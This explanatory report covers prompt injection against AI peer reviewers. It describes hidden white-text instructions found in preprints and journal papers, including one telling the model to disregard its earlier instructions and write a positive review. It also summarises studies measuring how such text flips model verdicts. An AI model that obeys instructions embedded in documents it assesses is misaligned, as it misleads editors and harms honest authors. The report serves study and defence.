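# Manipulation of AI Reviewers in Peer Review and Other Lightly Supervised Evaluation

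## Where language models enter peer review, and why text can mislead them

Peer review is the assessment of scholarly work by other specialists in the field before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Most of these reviewers are unpaid, and many are early in their careers. In the past few years, many have used large language models (LLMs) for part of the work. LLMs are AI systems that respond to text with text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some organisers have also used them, openly. An AI reviewer is a language model that assesses a submission, whether an organiser set it up or a human reviewer used a chatbot on their own initiative. Its report, score or recommendation is an AI review. Authors have always written with their reviewers in mind, and they can now also write for AI reviewers, which can respond to things a person would never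 notice.

Reviewers are under pressure to delegate largely because there are so many submissions. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that the programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. That is roughly one committee member per paper, and each paper needs several reviews. Journal submissions have also grown. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* had risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and traces nearly all of the rise to manuscripts with AI-generated writing.

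### From submission to decision

At *Organization Science*, a managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and similar problems. A deputy editor, who is a generalist, then decides whether it deserves a closer look, and a senior editor closer to the topic decides whether to send it to reviewers. If either editor rejects it at this stage, without full review, the decision is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, reviewers write comments and recommend a decision, which the editor can overrule. Gartenberg and colleagues' figures for the period after ChatGPT's release add up to 4,715 first submissions. Editors desk-rejected 2,240 of them, a little under half, and invited revisions of 485. The largest cut therefore comes before outside review.

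Computer scientists publish much of their work through conferences, which follow similar steps on a fixed schedule. Several reviewers read each paper, comment on it and score it, and the authors reply. An area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Area chairs can read the papers themselves, but they have many to handle before a deadline and rely on the reviews, so a distorted review can influence the final decision.

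Grant reviewers have no results to check, because a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. They judge a plan, a team and a budget mostly from the applicant's own prose. Funders typically recruit a panel before the applications arrive. The panel compares proposals competing for a limited sum, so an undeserved high score for one applicant can deprive another of funding. An agency official makes the final decision.

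### Four degrees of delegation

The damage a misled model can do depends on who else reads the manuscript. In the most informal arrangement, a reviewer uses a chatbot privately. The area chair or editor receives a report from a human reviewer and has no sign that a model was involved unless the reviewer discloses it. The reviewer may have read every page and used the chatbot only to improve the English, or may have read nothing except the chatbot's summary. Private use therefore can delegate an entire review to a model, even though it nominally delegates the least of any arrangement. Organisers' rules on private use vary, and so does compliance.

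An organiser can instead commission an AI review and show it beside the human ones. AAAI-26 did this on the largest scale so far, adding one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). The area chair knows which review came from a machine and can compare it with the other reviews and the paper, so an AI review that praises work the human reviewers found seriously flawed should look odd. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that an inflated AI review could still move some area chairs from rejection towards acceptance.

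With AI triage, a model sorts submissions early and its sorting decides which ones receive full human attention. Figures from *Organization Science* show why this is attractive. Human editors there desk-rejected 69.6% of the manuscripts whose abstracts a detector scored as mostly AI-generated, against 43.7% of those with little or no AI writing, and Gartenberg and colleagues add that "the humans are getting tired". A triage model would take over this screening. People would still read the papers it passed on, so a manipulated paper would eventually face a sceptical human reader. But they would not see the papers it held back, which might include an honest paper displaced by the manipulated one. Only the rejected author would complain about such an error, and that author cannot compare the two papers.

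Finally, the model can decide alone. People then see a verdict and perhaps a written justification, and they look at the manuscript only if somebody appeals or an auditor happens to select it. Mainstream scholarly opinion does not go this far. King and Worthington observe that earlier authors recommended AI only as a supplement to human reviews, but their own results point toward a larger role. They report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Other recent comparisons are mixed. Human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's did, while two editors at a cardiology journal, judging blind, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. But a model can write excellent reviews of honest manuscripts and still be easy to manipulate, so comparing review quality cannot settle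 how much to delegate.

### How many reviewers use language models

The most quoted figure comes from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had received reviews he found oddly wordy and offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the conference's reviews for AI-generated text. Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, took up the offer and screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a summary of *Nature*'s report. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

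These figures are a classifier's outputs, and nobody has confirmed them review by review. Pangram's tool sorts text into five classes, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. As a control, the company ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The tool misclassified about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and it classified none as fully AI-generated. If those rates hold, few reviewers who wrote every word themselves have been wrongly flagged. The control is a weaker test of whether the tool can distinguish a review that a person wrote and a chatbot polished from one that a chatbot wrote outright, because reviews from 2022 contain practically no examples of either. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that earlier work found detectors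 labelling polished text as wholly machine-written. It also finds that the newest commercial detectors have become much better at recognising fully AI-generated text. The 21% is therefore probably a good indication of scale, but a less reliable count of reviewers who delegated the whole job. ICLR used detectors only to pick out cases for area chairs, who had to find concrete evidence before the conference acted.

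Emi argues that those reviewers delegated their judgement and not only their prose, because scores rose with the amount of AI text in a review. The inference is weak on its own, since lenient reviewers may be more likely to use a chatbot. In a better comparison, from *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits. They still found that reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data, which suggests that the model influenced the content.

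Journals appear to lag behind machine-learning conferences in AI use. Pangram's detector, which also produced the ICLR figure, found some AI use in over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science*, so any faults in the ICLR figure apply here too. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), a separate detector study, classed 50 of 406 reviews at *Nature Communications* in 2025 (about 12%) as AI-generated and found almost none at ICLR in 2022 and 2023.

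In December 2025, *Nature* reported on a survey by the publisher Frontiers, which found that more than half of researchers had used AI in peer review. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (Frontiers, 2025) gives the share as 53% of reviewers, from a sample of 1,645 active researchers surveyed in May and June 2025. They came from 111 countries, according to *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, a digest of the *Nature* story. The survey asked how often respondents use AI tools when reviewing articles, so the 53% could include both someone who once tidied a paragraph and someone who uploads every manuscript. Frontiers's whitepaper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), acknowledges that regular use "remains limited" and describes much of the use as surface work such as polishing language and drafting text. Nearly a quarter of reviewers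 had increased their use over the past year. Frontiers has a commercial interest in the subject because it also offers reviewers its own AI tool.

The figures behind the 53% average differ widely by region. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) lists 77% for China, 46% for Europe and 31% for North America, so the average depends heavily on which countries are sampled. The 32% figure from IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* comes from the physical sciences, where the publisher invited 30,570 people in August 2025 and received 348 responses. With a response rate near 1%, the results may mostly reflect the views of people who cared enough to reply. Of those respondents, 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used generative AI to write the report on a paper they had co-authored.

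None of these numbers measures how often a manuscript's text reaches a model, which is what matters most for manipulation. A detector may flag a review that a model only polished, even if the reviewer pasted in nothing but their own draft and the model never saw the manuscript. Another reviewer may give the manuscript to a chatbot to summarize and then write the report by hand, in which case a detector of AI prose will not flag the review.

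### Instructions and material in one stream

When a reviewer uploads a manuscript to a chatbot and asks for a critical assessment, software extracts the text and combines it with the reviewer's request and the developer's standing instructions. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and generates its answer from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give a document's words less authority than the user's. This training only makes the intended behavior more likely, so a model may still follow a sentence in the manuscript as if it were an instruction.

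Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Someone places instructions in material that a model should only process, and the model follows them. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they did SQL injection. In peer review, the author plants an instruction in the paper, a reviewer uploads the file to a model in good faith, and the assessment that comes back may show no trace of the instruction.

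An instruction in plain view would embarrass its author as soon as a human read the page, but a PDF can hide it. The file specifies which characters to draw, where to put them, and their size and colour. A person sees the finished page, while extraction software usually collects the characters and may ignore whether they are visible, so text in the same colour as the page reaches the model like any other text. A hidden instruction is text that people are unlikely to see but that tells a language model reading the file what to do. Reporters and researchers found examples in preprints in 2025.

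The text a machine extracts from a PDF can differ from the visible page even when nobody intends to deceive. When Pangram prepared the ICLR papers for screening, Emi reports, an ordinary PDF parser often mishandled line numbers, images and tables, and the company switched to optical character recognition, which works from an image of the page. An AI reviewer may therefore receive a scrambled version of an honest author's table and criticise the table for the parser's errors.

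### Obeying an instruction and being swayed by wording

A model that follows a hidden instruction produces what the instruction specifies instead of assessing the paper. An AI reviewer can also go wrong while doing what the organiser asked, if its verdict depends on phrasing that has no bearing on the science. Li and colleagues formalise this by letting V(x) be the merit that a consensus of careful human reviewers would assign to manuscript x, and f(x) the AI reviewer's score. The author looks for a reworded version x′ for which f(x′) is well above f(x) while V(x′) stays about equal to V(x). The reworded version contains no text addressed to the model or hidden from the reader.

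The two weaknesses call for different remedies. A reliable boundary between instructions and material would stop hidden instructions, but reworded abstracts would work as well as before, because an abstract is material that the model should weigh. Checks can also find hidden instructions in a file and rules can forbid them, whereas a reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing and often is. Human reviewers respond to good prose too, and clear writing is a merit in a paper. A higher AI score after a rewrite therefore proves little until people have judged both versions and found no improvement.

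## Hidden instructions found in preprints and published papers

On 1 July 2025, Shogo Sugiyama and Ryosuke Eguchi of Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, an online server where researchers post preprints (papers that have not yet gone through peer review). The instructions, written in text that was white or too small for a person to notice, asked for positive reviews. Most of the papers were in computer science. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including KAIST in South Korea, Waseda University in Japan, Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University.

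Two more counts followed within days, each with 18 papers, one more than Nikkei's. One is in Lin (2025), *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, a commentary by a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul. The other is by *Nature*, which found authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The institution counts probably differ so much because Nikkei included only lead authors' institutions, while *Nature* included every author's.

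These numbers don't measure how common the practice is. Lin searched arXiv on 7 July for phrases like the ones Nikkei had reported, so the search would have missed instructions worded differently. It also covered only public copies. Authors usually submit one copy of a paper to a conference in confidence and post another as a preprint, so the count would leave out anyone who removed the instructions from the preprint. The figure of 18 is therefore a minimum, but even a figure several times higher would be a small fraction of the many thousands of papers arXiv receives each month.

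Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint servers (SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv) and looked for published papers through Google Scholar, but found no hidden instructions. Lin suggested that either the tactic was new and had not yet spread from arXiv, or it depended on technical knowledge and habits particular to computer science.

### What the hidden text asked for

Lin sorted the 18 papers into four types.

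| Type | What the hidden text asks the model to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | Write only a positive review, in some versions without mentioning weaknesses | 10 |
| Accept paper | Recommend acceptance, for reasons that the text supplies | 3 |
| Combined | Both of the above | 2 |
| Detailed outline | Follow a plan for the whole review, with strengths to praise and minor faults to mention | 3 |

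The detailed outlines list four strengths, including novelty and technical depth, and four minor weaknesses, such as the formatting of figures. They instruct the model to call the strengths groundbreaking and the weaknesses easy to fix. Including a few small complaints makes the review look normal, since one with no criticism might make an area chair suspicious. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* describes a 186-word text of this kind that authors had hidden in the space after a full stop.

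Lin's table also shows how much the authors copied. The 18 papers contain only six distinct texts, and seven papers share one of them word for word. The combined type joins two of the others. A search for known phrases will exaggerate this uniformity, but seven groups of authors are unlikely to have written identical sentences independently.

*Nature* suggested that the hidden instructions may have a common origin in a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia. He proposed that people getting harsh conference reviews from language models hide some guidance for the model in their papers. Six of the 18 papers Lin lists went up on arXiv before that month, one of them in December 2022, judging by their arXiv identifiers, which record the month a paper was first posted. But Lin lists a second or third version of all six, and authors can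 add text whenever they upload a new version. Smithsonian magazine gives December 2024 as the posting date of a paper that is probably a later version of one of the six, first posted in June 2024, because it has the same unusual wording. Half of the 18 papers first appeared in May or June 2025. These dates are consistent with the practice spreading after Lorraine's post, but they do not prove that the authors had seen it.

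### How authors and universities responded

A KAIST professor condemned the practice and announced the withdrawal of one of the papers, according to The Decoder. Lin reports that the university promised to write AI guidelines. Researchers withdrew several other papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them.

Other researchers disagreed about how serious it was to hide instructions in papers. Gitanjali Yadav, a biologist at India's National Institute of Plant Genome Research, told *Nature* that directing messages at language models should count as academic misconduct. James Heathers, who investigates errors and fraud in published science, said that the people hiding the instructions were trying to turn others' dishonesty to their own advantage. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, at first thought the idea was brilliant. He had recently received a review that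 still contained a chatbot's offer of a revised version with "improved clarity and structure". He thought that when a chatbot produces a negative review, an algorithm is damaging the author's career. A researcher quoted in The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* guessed that about one paper in ten receives at least one ChatGPT review.

### Were the instructions traps?

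An anonymous Waseda professor who co-authored one of the papers defended the hidden text to Nikkei as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI to evaluate papers. The professor argued that because only a machine would normally read the hidden instruction, it checks whether reviewers obey the ban.

This argument has some force. The instruction cannot affect the judgement of reviewers who read the paper themselves, because they will never see it. It affects only reviews written with a model's help, which already break the rules at such a conference. Authors who suspect that a chatbot wrote their review also have little chance of proving it unless the reviewer is as careless as Poisot's was.

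Lin replies that a trap would not need to ask for praise. A real one, which security specialists call a honeypot, would contain something neutral or plainly absurd, such as an instruction to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author. All 18 papers on Lin's list contained instructions that would benefit their authors. Lin also objects that the defence lets authors choose their explanation afterwards, which Lin calls "Schrödinger's misconduct". They may get a better review if nobody finds the instruction, and can say it was a test if somebody does.

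Lin's first point is the stronger, because asking for praise is also a poor way to detect AI reviewers. The author cannot tell whether an enthusiastic review came from a model that followed the instruction or a person who liked the paper. To use the trap for its stated purpose, the author would have to report a favourable review to the area chair and ask for it to be thrown out. Conference organisers who set their own traps ask for telltale phrases instead, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes.

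The defence is more plausible for some of the 18 papers than for others. Five of them, three of the acceptance type and two combined, supply fixed wording about the paper's rigour and novelty that an author could look for in the review. But those papers also include a request for acceptance, so at best they combine a trap with an attempt to get a better result. The detailed outlines are much harder to defend as traps, because a review that follows one will have a sensible mix of strengths and small faults and is less likely to reveal that an AI wrote it.

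Evidence other than the wording can also show intent. An author who wanted to catch reviewers using AI could have sent the programme chairs or a colleague a dated message before submitting, describing the hidden text and the sign it should produce. The author's response to the reviews is also relevant, especially whether they reported a suspicious review that favoured them. The conference's rules matter too, because if reviewers are allowed to use AI, a trap would catch people who had done nothing wrong. The Waseda professor's explanation became public only after reporters had found the text, so it is much weaker evidence than a message sent beforehand would be.

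Most of these papers had several authors, and one author can add white text to a shared manuscript without the others noticing. The text shows that somebody added it deliberately, but not that every listed author knew.

### Two finds from November 2026

Lin's search in July 2025 found no published papers with hidden instructions. In October 2026 a Taylor & Francis journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, published one by five authors at Northeast Forestry University in China, with funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The hidden text told an AI reviewer to disregard its earlier instructions, write a positive review and leave out anything negative. It was in white one-point type in the data availability statement, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Zeynep Arsel,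 a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the paper on LinkedIn, and Taylor & Francis opened an investigation.

Taylor & Francis announced on 19 November that it had retracted the article. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors admitted adding the concealed instruction when they revised the paper. The notice cites a breach of the publisher's editorial policies and adds that the corresponding author agreed to the retraction. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026), which appeared in the United States a day later, still describes the investigation as open, so accounts of the case may seem to conflict.

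This case is much firmer than those of 2025 because the authors confirmed that the text was deliberate, which would otherwise have to be inferred from the file. Authors normally revise a manuscript after reviewers have commented on it, so the mention of a revised version means these authors had probably read at least one round of reports before they added the instruction. They may have suspected that a model had written one of those reports, or simply wanted an easier second round. Neither the lead author nor the university replied to reporters' requests for comment.

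The instruction also remained in the paper through production, when staff or software prepare the accepted text for publication. Arsel told Jones that the final copyediting seemed to have failed. She saw the case as a sign of wider problems: reviewers do not read their assigned papers, authors try to game a ruthless system, and publishers hand critical steps to machines.

Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, found another example in a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found none. According to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026), he was searching Google Scholar for injected prompts out of curiosity. He searched the preprint for a word that such prompts often contain and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph. It contained a request for a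 review that was balanced but good in the end. Brown reported it on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and wrote that he could see no reasonable interpretation except that it was an instruction to an AI reviewer.

The paper later appeared in a journal without the text box. That difference alone does not show who removed it or whether the reviewers' copy contained it. But it does show that Lin's search of published papers can miss hidden instructions that were in earlier manuscripts. Finding out how often journals receive such manuscripts would require searching the submitted files, which only the journals hold.

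The two cases from 2026 give some support to Lin's first explanation, that the tactic was new and would spread. One came from biomedical engineering and the other from a server best known for social science. But they are only two cases, and each was found because someone happened to notice it.

### Rules and penalties for authors

The publisher policies that Lin reviewed in July 2025 governed reviewers' use of AI. Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited it in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. None of these rules settles what should happen to an author who writes instructions to the model. Lin wanted the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, and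 similar bodies to prohibit the practice explicitly.

General definitions of misconduct do not fit hidden instructions well either. The US federal definition covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and authors who hide an instruction may have done none of these. Existing misconduct rules do not clearly address manipulation aimed at AI, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's summary of a study of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors. Lin nevertheless classes the practice as a new form of research misconduct, even when the model ignores the instruction.

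In a July 2025 statement, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) similarly called it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable review from a language model. They rejected the defence that reviewers should not have been using AI, and compared the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept it. They accepted hidden prompts meant only to detect AI use, so their rule depends on the author's purpose. The organisers had found a handful of accepted papers with hidden prompts, but let the papers stand because the conference was about to begin.

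ICLR, the conference whose reviews Pangram screened, treated hidden instructions as collusion in its 2026 policy. If a reviewer submits a favourable review that a hidden instruction produced, the author has requested and received a positive review, and the reviewer is responsible for submitting it. Both can face penalties, which may include desk rejection of their own papers. Organisers do not need a new category of offence under this approach, since conferences already punish authors and reviewers who trade favours. The collusion label fits less well when the reviewer did not know the instruction existed.

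In September 2026, South Korea's science ministry completed an ethics guide on the use of AI in publicly funded research. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed it as a ban on hidden prompts. *'AI로 연구' 이것은 지켜라…'국가R＆D AI 연구윤리 가이드' 마련* (유, 2026) reports that, under the guide, people who assess projects or papers must not enter the material into outside AI systems and must rely on their own expertise. The people they assess must not use hidden prompts or similar means to get around legitimate criteria or distort the result. The ministry presents the guide's main principles as recommendations and plans to supply a self-assessment checklist and a disclosure form.

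The consequences so far have depended largely on when somebody found the text. Authors who withdrew a preprint or conference paper lost time and some reputation, but could submit the work again elsewhere. Papers already accepted at ICML kept their place in the conference. The biomechanics paper left its authors with a retraction on their permanent record, although they did much the same thing as the others.

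### Did any instruction change a decision?

A hidden instruction can get a paper accepted only if a model reads and follows it, the reviewer submits the resulting review without correcting it, and the editor or area chair gives that review enough weight to change the decision. Nikkei, *Nature* and Lin all examined the papers themselves, which contain no record of who or what has read them. *Nature* reported that the effect of the instructions was unclear.

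Lin tried the prompts on a chatbot and found that they made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. This small, informal test suggests that whether hidden text works can depend on what the reviewer asks the model to do.

Acceptance does not show that a hidden prompt worked. Some of the ICML papers with hidden prompts might have been good enough to get in anyway, and the conference had banned reviewers from using AI to write reviews, which should have reduced the number of models reading them. The biomechanics case seems to offer better evidence because the authors added the instruction only on revision. The journal could in principle compare the reports from before and after, and ask the reviewers whether they had used a model. But second reports tend to be more favorable anyway, since authors have usually fixed some of the problems reviewers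 raised. Separating the instruction's effect from that of an improved manuscript requires giving a model the same paper with and without the hidden text.

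## How far hidden instructions move an AI review in controlled tests

Results from several research groups range from complete control over the verdict to no measurable effect, and groups testing the same model have sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how generously the model rated papers without hidden instructions, what the reviewer asked it to do, and what the researchers counted as success.

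### A urology paper with planted flaws

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, made three altered versions of a urology paper, with flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. They had three small commercial models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) review the original and each altered version 30 times in each condition. In some conditions, the file contained a sentence in white text that praised the article and recommended accepting it without revision.

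When the reviewer's request was neutral, the models never recommended acceptance without the hidden sentence and almost always did with it. Average quality scores on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude.

The hidden sentence also made the reviews worse at finding flaws. Choi and colleagues measured how often a review identified every flaw planted in a version, and this rate fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from the version with faulty methods, where the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. For flaws in the results and discussion, the rate was below 0.5% even without hidden text, so it had little room to fall. When a review had to mention only one planted flaw to count, only the version with faulty results showed a significant drop, from 74.4% to 62.2%. Many reviews therefore mentioned a real flaw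 and recommended acceptance anyway. A reviewer who skipped to the recommendation would miss this mismatch, though an attentive area chair might notice it.

The team repeated the test with a strict prompt that encouraged the models to be critical. Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time the hidden sentence was there. Gemini's score rose by 2.98 points, more than under the neutral prompt. Choi and colleagues describe the inflation as worse, but the larger rise came from a lower starting score. The scale stops at 5, so Gemini's average without the hidden sentence must have been about 2 or lower. The strict prompt had made Gemini about half a point harsher on untouched manuscripts, but with the hidden sentence, Gemini scored about the same under both prompts.

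Under the strict prompt, GPT-4o mini almost never recommended outright acceptance, with or without hidden text. But with the hidden sentence, it recommended minor revision for every manuscript and gave higher scores. Choi and colleagues do not count this as resistance, and a request for minor revisions is nearly as good as acceptance for an author.

With thirty runs per condition, these figures are precise for this paper and these models. Every version came from a single manuscript, so the results may not apply to other papers.

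### Pushing verdicts in both directions

A medical study covers more papers, though with only one review of each per condition. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, collected 180 manuscripts in critical care and cardiology, half of them preprints and half recently published articles. In July and August 2025 they uploaded each one to GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 and asked whether a journal should accept it. They then hid a sentence in the manuscript asking for the opposite of the model's first recommendation, and asked again. In a third round they kept the hidden sentence but warned the model in the request to rely on its own evaluation, disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and report any it found.

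The hidden sentence reversed 608 of 720 recommendations (84.4%). When the model was warned, 553 (76.8%) still differed from its original verdict. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning a model does not meaningfully protect it.

In 643 of the 720 cases behind these totals, the model had recommended acceptance on first reading, so the hidden sentence was meant to get the paper rejected. No author would try that with their own paper. Only the other 77 cases tested whether hidden text could turn a rejection into an acceptance. The warning's effect looks different when the two directions are separated.

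| Model | Pushed towards acceptance, no warning | Pushed towards acceptance, with warning | Pushed towards rejection, no warning | Pushed towards rejection, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 124 of 153 | 133 of 153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 161 of 165 | 145 of 165 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 177 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 88 of 148 | 67 of 148 |
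| All four | 58 of 77 | 31 of 77 | 550 of 643 | 522 of 643 |

The warning cut the success rate of pushes towards acceptance from 75% to 40%, but that of pushes towards rejection only from 86% to 81%. It therefore helped much more against pushes towards acceptance, the outcome authors want, than the combined total suggests. But the improvement amounts to only 27 verdicts, 12 of them from Claude, and DeepSeek contributes almost nothing because it had originally rejected only three manuscripts.

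The study also cannot separate the effect of the hidden text from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's verdicts, because no model reviewed the same unaltered manuscript twice. This matters most for the 77 initial rejections. The model would probably have accepted some of the 58 papers successfully pushed towards acceptance if it had simply read the unaltered file again. The rejections were not purely random, since 63 fell on preprints and only 14 on published articles. If they had been, a second reading would have reversed about nine in ten of them, because the models accepted 89% of manuscripts overall.

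Chance cannot explain the shifts towards rejection in the same way. These models rarely rejected anything, so a second reading without hidden text would have reversed only a small share of the 643 acceptances, whereas the hidden text reversed 550. Authors have little practical use for instructions that push a review towards rejection, but these reversals are the study's best evidence that the models followed the hidden sentence.

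GPT-4's figures also probably include some random variation. Hidden recommendations to reject succeeded nine more times with the warning than without it, and it is hard to see why warning a model against such recommendations would make it follow them more often.

Detecting the hidden text did not mean a model would resist it. After the warning, DeepSeek reported the hidden sentence in 61.1% of manuscripts, yet its verdict differed from the original in 179 of the 180. Gemini reported it in 45.5% and Claude in 98.8%, while GPT-4 never did. Without a warning, only Claude identified the text, in 19 manuscripts, and it refused to review those on ethical grounds.

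A warning may therefore be more useful for revealing hidden instructions than for preventing them from influencing the review. If the chatbot's answer reports a hidden instruction, the reviewer can discard the review and tell the editor, even if the model's verdict has shifted. But this requires the reviewer to add the warning and read the whole answer, and it would not have helped with GPT-4.

### Generous models have little room to rise

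Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested ten models on 1,000 randomly chosen ICLR 2024 submissions. Each model reviewed every paper three times: once unaltered, once with an added sentence that called it really good and asked for high scores, and once with an added sentence that called it really bad and asked for low ones. The table gives the share of ratings that were borderline accept or higher. Human reviewers of the same papers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

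| Model | Unaltered | With praise | With criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

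Six of the ten models gave favourable ratings to at least 85% of the unaltered papers, even though they were told in the prompt that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter. Only two models exceeded 95%, although Keuper writes in the abstract that many did. But a model that rates 90% of papers favourably is still far more lenient than the human reviewers.

This leniency makes hidden praise look weaker than it is. Praise raised Mistral Medium's rate only from 99% to 100%, the maximum. The criticism lowered the same model's rate to 0%, so the added text clearly could control its verdict. GPT-5 mini, whose rate on unaltered papers was closest to that of the human reviewers, had much more room to rise, and praise raised its rate from 54% to 100%.

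The three models at the bottom of the table probably seem resistant only because they handled the task badly. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were invalid, most often a 4, which is not on the scale. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate. A careless reviewer would avoid these three models, since they can't fill in the review form properly.

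Keuper placed the added sentence directly before the converted text of each paper. The percentages therefore measure its effect once it reaches the model, not how often hidden text in a PDF would get that far. In a smaller test with PDFs, ChatGPT read white and tiny text, but Gemini's chat service did not, apparently because it worked from an image of the page.

Keuper also compared the content of the reviews by converting passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring the distances between them. The added sentences hardly changed the models' summaries of the papers but did shift the strengths and weaknesses the models listed. Someone who checked only the summaries for accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

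If an AI reviewer approves nearly every paper, its approval carries little information, even when the author is honest, and a hidden instruction gains an author almost nothing. A manipulator has much more to gain from a model that distinguishes between papers, which is also the kind an editor would have reason to consult.

### Tests in which hidden text did little

Hidden instructions found in real preprints do not always work. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested one such instruction on two papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times with the instruction and five times without it. With the instruction, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The instruction asked for a positive review with no negatives, but every review still listed weaknesses. Ten pairs of reviews are too few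 to rule out a small effect, and GPT-4o rated both papers highly even without the instruction.

Collu and colleagues then wrote their own instructions and tested them on 26 rejected papers, using review requests based on a survey of researchers. The instructions generally succeeded with GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but the results there depended heavily on how well the text suited the model. Collu and colleagues also tested instructions that others had proposed earlier and found that these had a weaker effect or none, so some authors who hid text in their preprints may have risked their reputations without gaining anything.

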